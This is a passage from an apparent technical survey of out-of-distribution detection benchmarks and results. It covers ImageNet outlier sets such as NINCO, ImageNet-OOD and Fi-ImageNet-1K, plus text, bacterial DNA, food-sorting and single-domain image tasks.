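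Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a clean and difficult outlier set requires someone to look at every image. For NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), they chose 64 classes, 35 of them from Species and the rest mainly from websites or from collections of food, indoor objects and scenes. They interpreted ImageNet's classes broadly so that no detector would lose points for a reasonable answer. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because "orangutan" is one of the names of an ImageNet class, although the class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. They then inspected each picture, with a ViT's top five ImageNet predictions on screen as a reminder, and dropped anything ambiguous, which left 5,879 images.

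Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the 64 classes for variety and difficulty, so they are not a random sample of unknown things. They recommend reporting results class by class, since an average can hide severe failures. The best detector overall, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98 per cent of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84 per cent of the donuts, which they confuse with bagels. The pictures contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions, since a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K's labels, which include fur seals, identified 92 per cent of the seals correctly.

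NINCO also includes 17 synthetic unit tests of 400 images each, such as plain black, white or grey pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10 per cent of its images. The Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey picture when used with a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, but none with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The plain Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. These failures matter because a faulty camera or a covered lens can produce such pictures.

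Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) were more concerned about image style. NINCO's pictures come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a detector might reject them for their style rather than their content. For *ImageNet-OOD*, they took outliers from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K's. They removed every ImageNet-1K class and all classes above or below one in the class hierarchy. They also removed all living organisms, because everyday categories such as "herbivore" cut across the biological ones. They then spent 20 hours comparing the remaining classes with similar ones in ImageNet-1K and dropped lookalikes such as "viola", which people can hardly tell from "violin".

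The final set has 637 classes and 31,807 images, which were reviewed one last time for mislabelled pictures. That review took six hours, or about 0.7 seconds per image if one person did it. It can't have been as thorough as the work on NINCO, so some incidental contamination may remain. The set contains no animals or plants, which make up more than half of NINCO's classes.

### Detectors that respond to style

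Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent for five of the detectors. In the last column, the in-distribution images are sketches of ImageNet's classes. A detector of new classes should accept these sketches.

| Detector | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
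|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but falls slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beats MSP by even one point. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky attribute the lost gains to style. Among the images on which the detectors disagreed most, ViM tended to reject those that looked like textures, and ASH those that looked like text. Both kinds seemed more common in OpenImage-O.

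Similarity in content could also explain the result, because many ImageNet-OOD classes are closely related to known ones, and ViM also did poorly on near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which contains restyled pictures of known classes. They divided each set into 100 groups by the images' distance from their closest ImageNet pictures, using features from a network not trained on ImageNet. At equal distances, ViM, ReAct and Energy (a score that combines all the logits) detected restyled known objects more easily than new ones. The difference was not statistically significant for MSP. This is better evidence that style matters, though equal distance in one network's features doesn't guarantee that two groups are equally hard to detect.

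They also tested the detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so a detector using it should score about 50 per cent. Scores on ImageNet-OOD were close to that. But the detectors confidently rejected blurred ImageNet pictures and tended to accept noisy ones, so part of their response to corruption doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

Because detectors are sensitive to style, they reject altered pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and users lose those correct labels. Full-spectrum tests had left open whether this happens. At the threshold that rejects 75 per cent of ImageNet-OOD, MSP rejected 18 per cent of the correctly labelled ImageNet images and 54 per cent of the correctly labelled corrupted ones. For ViM the figures were 22 and 85 per cent.

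The maximum logit's small gain on ImageNet-OOD is of doubtful value. The maximum logit separated outliers from misclassified ImageNet images better than MSP did (61.8 against 54.7 per cent), but was slightly worse at separating them from correctly classified ones (86.3 against 86.9). It therefore more readily accepts images the classifier gets wrong, which doesn't help a user who wants to catch the classifier's mistakes.

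Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that newer detectors bring no practical benefit over MSP, but that may hold only for networks like theirs. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ViM and both Mahalanobis distances clearly beat MSP on NINCO with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Differences in style may have contributed to that advantage, and testing the same detectors and ViT on ImageNet-OOD would help show whether they did.

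### One network on eight outlier sets

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the same network, EVA02-L, on all the main ImageNet outlier sets, including their own, Fi-ImageNet-1K. For each set and measure, they report the best result from 21 detectors. They also tested the network on the clean images that remained after Bitterwolf and colleagues checked a sample of 400 from each set. All figures except the number of images are percentages.

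| Outlier set | Images | Contaminated share | AUROC, full set | FPR95, full set | AUROC, cleaned sample | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 2.5 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 4.9 | 98.8 | 5.8 | 99.0 | 4.3 |
| Textures | 5,640 | 25.6 | 94.1 | 21.2 | 98.3 | 9.7 |
| SSB-easy | 50,000 | 53.4 | 92.1 | 30.0 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 41.6 | 92.7 | 33.1 | 94.4 | 24.0 |
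| NINCO | 5,879 | – | 96.7 | 16.9 | – | – |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | – | 96.2 | 18.8 | – | – |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 655 | – | 84.2 | 65.0 | – | – |

The $1-p/2$ ceiling for SSB-hard would be 79.2 per cent, but EVA02-L reaches 92.7. As on Textures, many of the contaminated images must score lower than ordinary ImageNet images. The full-set AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROC on clean outliers and the AUROC on contaminated images, $A_{\text{cont}}$:

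$$92.7\approx 0.584\times 94.4+0.416\times A_{\text{cont}}.$$

This gives an $A_{\text{cont}}$ of about 90, meaning that an ordinary ImageNet image outscores a contaminated one in about nine comparisons out of ten, almost as often as it outscores a clean outlier. The same calculation for FPR95 suggests the detector accepts roughly 46 per cent of the contaminated images, compared with 24 per cent of the clean outliers and 95 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images. Both estimates are rough, because the cleaned sample has only 208 images and a different detector performs best on the full set.

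Many of the known objects are probably in the background or partly hidden, and others may be of a kind that is rare in ImageNet's training images. If a future network recognised these objects as easily as ordinary ones, its measured score on SSB-hard would fall towards 79.

Even when contamination doesn't set a hard limit on scores, it can badly distort a comparison. On the full sets, SSB-easy has a slightly lower AUROC than SSB-hard and almost the same FPR95. In the cleaned samples, EVA02-L accepts 7 per cent of the easy outliers and 24 per cent of the hard ones. The samples are small, but that gap is more than four times its standard error. Textures also looks harder than NINCO until the zebras and other known objects are removed. Contamination may have lowered DINOv3's scores on SSB-hard too, though probably by less, since that test had only 200 known classes.

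### Outliers from ImageNet's own validation set

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that ImageNet's original annotators saw a picture with one proposed label and only had to confirm it. Someone who sees an unfamiliar fish with the label "electric ray" may well say yes. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. Most of the mislabelled pictures show another ImageNet class, but a few show none of the 1,000 classes.

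Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1K, which appeared in September 2026, starting from the 2,597 validation images that the relabelling had left without a class. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of them as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain. Outliers from this set were collected the same way as the in-distribution images, so style should give a detector little help.

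For each image, the new annotators had five kinds of evidence: a description by the language model GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, the ImageNet classes that an image-text model ranked closest, and the classes that people most often confuse with the original label. The labelling then had three stages.

1. Two annotators independently judged whether the image was an outlier, in-distribution or ambiguous. To call it an outlier, an annotator had to name what it showed and find no ImageNet object anywhere in the picture.
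2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them to discuss the image. Unless all three reached the same verdict, they marked it as ambiguous.

They accepted 655 images as outliers, covering 522 different things. They found a known class in another 962 and left 980 as ambiguous. The earlier annotators had marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet class, but 197 of these did show one. So a single round of careful labelling can still leave many errors, which is a reason for some caution about NINCO and ImageNet-OOD too.

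Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight supervised backbones. Six were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K or trained on it from scratch, and two were frozen with a linear classifier on top. The table shows each backbone's best result from the 21 detectors, in per cent, with its NINCO result for comparison.

| Backbone | Fi-ImageNet-1K: FPR95 | Fi-ImageNet-1K: AUROC | NINCO: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only | 80.2 | 74.2 | 59.4 |
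| SwinV2-B | 73.3 | 77.9 | 32.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 69.2 | 80.3 | 26.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 24.2 |
| DINOv2-g, frozen | 68.7 | 77.5 | 29.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 67.8 | 83.1 | 17.0 |
| EVA02-L | 65.0 | 84.2 | 16.9 |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | 64.4 | 81.0 | 18.1 |

The lowest FPR95, 64.4 per cent, came from DINOv3-7B with a relative Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to the same length. At the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of in-distribution images, this detector also accepts about 420 of the 655 outliers. None of the other 22 classifiers had a lower FPR95.

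Stronger backbones helped less on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on NINCO. Switching from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L lowered FPR95 by 42.5 points on NINCO but by only 15.2 on Fi-ImageNet-1K. Under the normal model, the AUROCs imply that the distance between in-distribution and outlier scores grew by about 1.0 standard deviation on NINCO and 0.5 on Fi-ImageNet-1K. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K still lowered FPR95 in all seven pairs of otherwise matched models, by an average of 4.7 points compared with training on ImageNet-1K alone.

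Fi-ImageNet-1K is the hardest of the 15 sets in the study by FPR95, but not by AUROC. EVA02-L has a slightly lower AUROC on ImageNet-1K-OOD, a random selection of ImageNet-21K classes, where it scores 83.3 per cent with an FPR95 of 48.2 per cent. About a third of that set's images show known classes, and on a cleaned sample AUROC rises to 91.3 per cent and FPR95 falls to 35.7 per cent. Among the clean tests, Fi-ImageNet-1K is the hardest by both measures.

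### Reasons to doubt Fi-ImageNet-1K

The set's small size doesn't explain its difficulty. The standard error of EVA02-L's FPR95 is about 1.9 points, and its FPR95 on the next hardest set is 16.8 points lower. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the other sets, and the average FPR95 stayed within 0.13 points of the full-set result. This set's 655 images show 522 different things, so no single class can dominate the score, as one can when all the outliers come from ten CIFAR-10 classes. But the set is too small to show which leading detector is best, because the top two usually differ by little more than the sampling error.

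Remaining label errors would not change the result much either. If one in ten of the 655 images did show a known class and EVA02-L accepted all of those, its FPR95 on the other images would still be 61 per cent.

The way the images were selected is a more serious concern. Each one is in the set because a search for a known class returned it and a person then confirmed the wrong label. They make up 1.3 per cent of the validation set, and a person has already mistaken each one for a known class, so they should be much harder to detect than a random unknown object. An FPR95 of 64.4 per cent measures performance on these lookalikes and is a poor guide to how many unknown objects a deployed system would accept.

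The same collection process produced ImageNet's training set. If 1.3 per cent of those images also show something outside the 1,000 classes, networks have trained on roughly 16,000 images wrongly labelled as one of those classes. A network that has learned to call some barbs "electric ray" is following its training data when it accepts another barb as a known class. The Fi-ImageNet-1K images are arguably not out-of-distribution in Hendrycks and Gimpel's original sense of coming from a different distribution. They count as outliers only because their true labels are not among the 1,000.

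Wrong training labels can't be the whole explanation, because the image-text models had no ImageNet-specific training and still accepted most of the outliers when given only ImageNet's class names. The same models accepted few of them once given the outliers' true names, so the pictures can be told apart. Searching the training set for similar errors and retraining a network without them would show how much the wrong labels matter.

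Rozumnyi and colleagues classify 358 of the 655 images (54.7 per cent) as fine-grained errors, where the object's true class is closely related to the original label. Examples include a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" and a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The other 297 are cruder mistakes, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" or a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

Close siblings are harder to detect, but they account for only part of the difficulty. Using MSP with ImageNet's class names, the eight image-text models accepted an average of 83.1 per cent of the fine-grained outliers and 75.6 per cent of the others, compared with 60.9 per cent on NINCO. Results for the supervised backbones are not split this way, so the balance may be different for them.

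Whether these errors matter depends on the application. Someone sorting holiday photographs loses little if a diesel locomotive is filed as electric or a hexagonal pattern as honeycomb. But mistaking one species for another could ruin a wildlife survey, so a detector that accepts most unfamiliar sibling species would be of little use there. For a system that mainly has to catch covered lenses and completely foreign objects, NINCO's unit tests and a clean far-OOD set are more relevant than Fi-ImageNet-1K.

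## Text, genomics and industrial images

Almost all the results so far come from everyday photographs, which also make up most of the pretraining data of image backbones. Pretraining may cover customer requests, DNA or images of food on a sorting line less well. The known classes in these domains may also be much more alike than trout and wardrobes.

### Requests to an assistant

Barkley and colleagues, who compared two label-free detectors on frozen image backbones, also ran them on two text benchmarks. One of them, CLINC150, contains short requests to a digital assistant that handles 150 intents, or kinds of request, such as transferring money or setting an alarm. The outliers are requests that match none of these intents. Known and unknown requests are similar in length and phrasing, so this resembles a near-OOD test.

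In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) cross-corpus test, the in-distribution texts are sentences from film reviews, and the outliers are 500 texts from each of several other collections. A detector can identify the outliers by topic or style, which makes this more like a far-OOD test.

A language model computes a feature vector for every token (a word or part of a word), but the detectors take one vector per text, so Barkley and colleagues averaged the token vectors. They ran ReSCOPED, their local detector, with the noise level they had chosen on SVHN vs CelebA and did no tuning on text. The backbones are BERT, a language model from 2018, and three sizes of Qwen3, a family from 2025. All four are frozen, and the scores are AUROCs in per cent.

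| Frozen backbone | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis score rises by 11.2 points from BERT to the largest Qwen3. Under the normal model, FPR95 falls from about 69 to 42 per cent, so the assistant would still accept about two in five of the requests it should refuse. The area under the precision-recall curve for outliers (roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over thresholds) rises from 44.7 to 68.3 per cent.

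Scores on SST show no such improvement. None of the Qwen3 models matches BERT's 96.5 per cent with the Mahalanobis distance. The DINOv3 image networks similarly improved with size on CIFAR-100 but not on SVHN. BERT and Qwen3 differ in architecture and training text as well as size, so size alone may not explain the lower SST scores. Within the Qwen3 family, increasing the size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raises the score by 4.7 points on CLINC150 and 1.2 on SST.

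Barkley and colleagues conclude that strong frozen language models rival or outperform fine-tuned ones. The best fine-tuned BERT in their comparison scored 82.1 per cent on CLINC150 and 98.1 on SST, so the frozen Qwen3 scores clearly higher on the first test and 3 points lower on the second. Qwen3 is also a newer and larger network than BERT. With the same detector, fine-tuning raised BERT's scores from 76.7 to 82.1 on CLINC150 and from 93.3 to 98.1 on SST, and it might help Qwen3 too.

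The text results support the claim that the two detectors converge as backbones grow, but the evidence comes almost entirely from SST. The gap on SST shrinks from 17.5 points to 0.2 because ReSCOPED catches up, while the Mahalanobis distance hardly improves.

An assistant can take these features from the same model that would answer the request, so it can refuse before the model writes anything. On one graphics card, ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds. Barkley and colleagues also scored requests token by token and found the early scores unstable. They illustrate this with one known and one unknown request, too few to tell how early a system could safely refuse.

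### Bacterial DNA

In the genomics benchmark, a classifier learns to assign DNA sequences, written as strings of the letters A, C, G and T, to known classes of bacteria. A detector has to flag sequences from bacterial classes that were absent from training. This matters in practice because a real sample may contain bacteria that nobody has catalogued.

In 2021, Fort and colleagues raised the best AUROC on this benchmark from 66 to 77 per cent with a BERT-style transformer pretrained without labels. Adding ten labelled examples from each outlier class raised it to 86 per cent. For this step they used a classifier with one hidden layer, rather than the linear one they used for images, so that it could learn features that pretraining without labels had not made explicit.

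The 66 per cent came from an earlier method, so the first gain reflects both pretraining and a new kind of model. Under the normal model, the three scores correspond to FPR95 values of about 86, 73 and 55 per cent. Even when given examples of every outlier class, the detector would accept more than half of the outliers, whereas the same number of examples was enough to nearly solve CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, since related bacteria can share identical stretches of DNA. These figures are five years old and are weak evidence of what current genomic models can do.

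### Food on a sorting machine

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, built an industrial test by dropping small objects through a prototype sorting machine and photographing each one once, in free fall, against a blue background. The dataset, published in January 2026, has 3,132,406 images in 444 classes. Of these classes, 387 are foods, including 12 varieties of wheat, and 57 are materials and objects such as glass, stones and coins.

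They defined four tasks, each with its own known classes. Almond has seven classes of almond product, Wheat has the 12 varieties, Kernels has 29 seeds and kernels, and Food-grade has 324 undamaged foods. Each task has four groups of outliers:

- Near: foods outside the task's known classes, such as 380 other food classes for Almond.
- Far: 51 of the non-food classes.
- Extreme: photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures.
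- Synthetic: 25 kinds of artificial image, such as noise and plain colours.

The images are unusually clean. Independent inspectors looked at 144 from every class, 63,936 in all, and found unexpected objects in 25. Contamination at that rate would lower the highest possible AUROC by only about 0.02 points. But the inspectors couldn't tell wheat varieties apart by eye, so the variety labels depend on the suppliers' quality control.

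Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors on two small networks trained from scratch. A sorter that throws away 5 per cent of good food is too wasteful, so they also report FPR99, the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 99 per cent of in-distribution images. The table compares MSP with GRAM, the best detector, which checks whether activations in several layers occur in their usual combinations. The figures are percentages, averaged over the four tasks and both networks.

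| Outliers | GRAM, AUROC | GRAM, FPR99 | MSP, AUROC | MSP, FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 88.1 | 54.6 | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| Far | 94.0 | 36.9 | 85.9 | 82.5 |
| Extreme | 99.99 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 75.8 |
| Synthetic | 99.9 | 2.4 | 77.7 | 79.7 |

GRAM detects outliers more easily the less they resemble food, as expected. MSP has a lower AUROC on landscapes and noise than on glass and stones, although the missing blue background alone would be enough to identify most of the landscape and noise images as outliers.

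Visual similarity explains only some of GRAM's errors on the Almond task. At the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of almond images, GRAM accepted 93.4 per cent of rye flakes and 79.4 per cent of blanched peanuts, which look somewhat like almond products. It also accepted 90.6 per cent of wood pellets and 57.6 per cent of cigarette butts, which a person would not confuse with almonds.

### Why CLIP fails on almonds

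Krumpl and colleagues also tested CLIP on the Almond task. With standard prompts, it classified only 20.3 per cent of the almond images correctly. Better class descriptions raised this to 34.7 per cent, while a small network trained from scratch reached 95.5 per cent. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for two CLIP-based detectors, MCM and GalLoP, and for a small ConvNeXt trained on the almond images with and without pretraining on ImageNet-1K. MCM uses the highest softmax probability over the class names, and GalLoP also learns from a few training images.

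| Network and detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names only (MCM) | 43.7 | 37.5 | 22.9 | 9.6 |
| CLIP, a few training images (GalLoP) | 73.7 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 87.3 |
| ConvNeXt from scratch, MSP | 73.1 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| ConvNeXt pretrained, MSP | 87.7 | 89.4 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| ConvNeXt from scratch, GRAM | 91.4 | 94.8 | 99.99 | 99.95 |
| ConvNeXt pretrained, GRAM | 93.6 | 94.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 |

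Krumpl and colleagues attribute CLIP's weak results to pretraining on web collections that contain few, if any, pictures from sorting machines. That probably explains much of the low classification accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain the detection scores. MCM is far below chance on synthetic images, which means it consistently ranks them as more almond-like than almonds. Reversing its score would give an AUROC of 90.4 per cent, so CLIP's outputs separate the two groups.

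The failure may come from comparing seven names that mean nearly the same thing. If an almond picture matches all seven about equally well, each gets a probability of about one in seven. A picture of noise that matches one name slightly better gets a higher top probability, so it looks more in-distribution. Testing a distance-based detector on CLIP's image features would show whether the features themselves are poor, but Krumpl and colleagues didn't do this.

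The ConvNeXt results are better evidence about pretraining, because the architecture stays the same. Pretraining raised MSP's near-OOD score by 14.6 points. ImageNet has little that resembles falling seeds and nuts, so prior exposure to the outlier classes probably doesn't explain most of that gain. It may explain more of the gain on the extreme group, which includes ImageNet photographs, as Krumpl and colleagues point out. GRAM gained only 2.2 points on near outliers and got slightly worse on the other three groups. Almond has only about 9,400 training images, so pretraining might help less on the larger tasks.

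### Models trained on a single kind of picture

Many specialised systems process only one kind of picture, such as tissue slides or satellite images. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (March 2026), Yang, Kar and colleagues tested detection on eight such datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and rubbish. They withheld roughly a third of the classes in each to serve as in-domain outliers. The out-of-domain outliers came from standard sets such as SVHN, Places365 and both CIFAR datasets, plus chest X-rays.

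The table shows averages, in per cent, for the Mahalanobis distance. FPR95 here treats outliers as the positive class, so it is the share of known images wrongly rejected.

| Backbone | Out-of-domain: AUROC | Out-of-domain: FPR95 | In-domain: AUROC | In-domain: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 99.6 | 1.1 | 62.3 | 81.2 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 91.4 | 22.3 | 72.7 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
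| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with a teacher | 95.6 | 13.9 | 77.6 | 59.1 |

Frozen DINOv2 almost always detects that an image is not a tissue slide, but it is poor at detecting unfamiliar types of tissue. Fine-tuning raises the in-domain score by about 10 points and lowers the out-of-domain score by about 8.

Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that training on a single domain removes the features that identify the domain. If every training image is a tissue slide, "looks like a slide" doesn't help to predict any label, so the network has no reason to keep that information. To measure how far the features shrink, they use the effective rank,

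$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over five directions and is zero elsewhere, the effective rank is 5. For a ResNet-50 trained on six classes of colon tissue it was 5.2, out of 2,048 dimensions.

As a remedy, they also train the network to predict a frozen DINOv2's features, with the differences between class averages removed. This raised the effective rank for colon tissue to 12.1 and improved both kinds of detection on average (last row of the table).

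The account fits the averages better than the individual datasets. Rock photographs kept an effective rank of 308, the highest of the eight, so detection should degrade least on them. But the fine-tuned DINOv2 had an out-of-domain FPR95 of 59.8 per cent on rocks and 0.06 per cent on colon tissue. This comparison is indirect because the ranks come from the ResNet-50. Visual style may matter more. FPR95 was below 5 per cent on tissue, satellite and clothing images, which look nothing like most of the outlier sets. It was between 29 and 60 per cent on food, rocks, yoga and rubbish, which are ordinary photographs like many of the outliers. Three of those four datasets also have fewer than 2,500 training images.

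### Coverage by pretraining or similarity of classes

When detection is difficult outside everyday photography, the reason could be that pretraining included little data of that kind or that the outliers closely resemble the known classes. Both reasons could apply to the Almond task's near outliers and to the genomics benchmark.

The frozen DINOv2 results separate the two factors best. In-domain FPR95 was high for both food (89.3 per cent) and colon tissue (100 per cent), although the web images used for pretraining very likely included many photographs of food and few slides of colon tissue. If coverage were decisive, unknown foods should have been much easier to detect than unknown tissue. Out-of-domain FPR95 was below 1 per cent for both. In-domain FPR95 averaged 83.7 per cent across the four datasets of ordinary photographs and 79.3 per cent across the other four, which contain tissue,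 satellite and clothing images.

Similarity therefore makes a large difference even when coverage is probably good. For colon tissue, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified 99.7 per cent of images from the known classes correctly, and fine-tuning DINOv2 cut the in-domain FPR95 from 100 to 37.2 per cent, so those images at least aren't simply too ambiguous. The text results are also consistent with an effect of similarity, since with the Mahalanobis distance as the detector, unknown requests are harder to detect than texts from another collection for every backbone.

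The effect of coverage remains uncertain because none of these studies measured how much of each domain the pretraining data contained, and the food and tissue classes may differ in how closely they resemble one another. CLIP's failure on almonds could come from poor coverage, near-identical class names or both. The ConvNeXt comparison shows that pretraining can help with images unlike those in the pretraining data, but not how much more a network would gain from pretraining on similar images. Measuring that would require pretraining the same network on equally large sets of web photographs and sorting-machine images, then testing both versions on the same near outliers.
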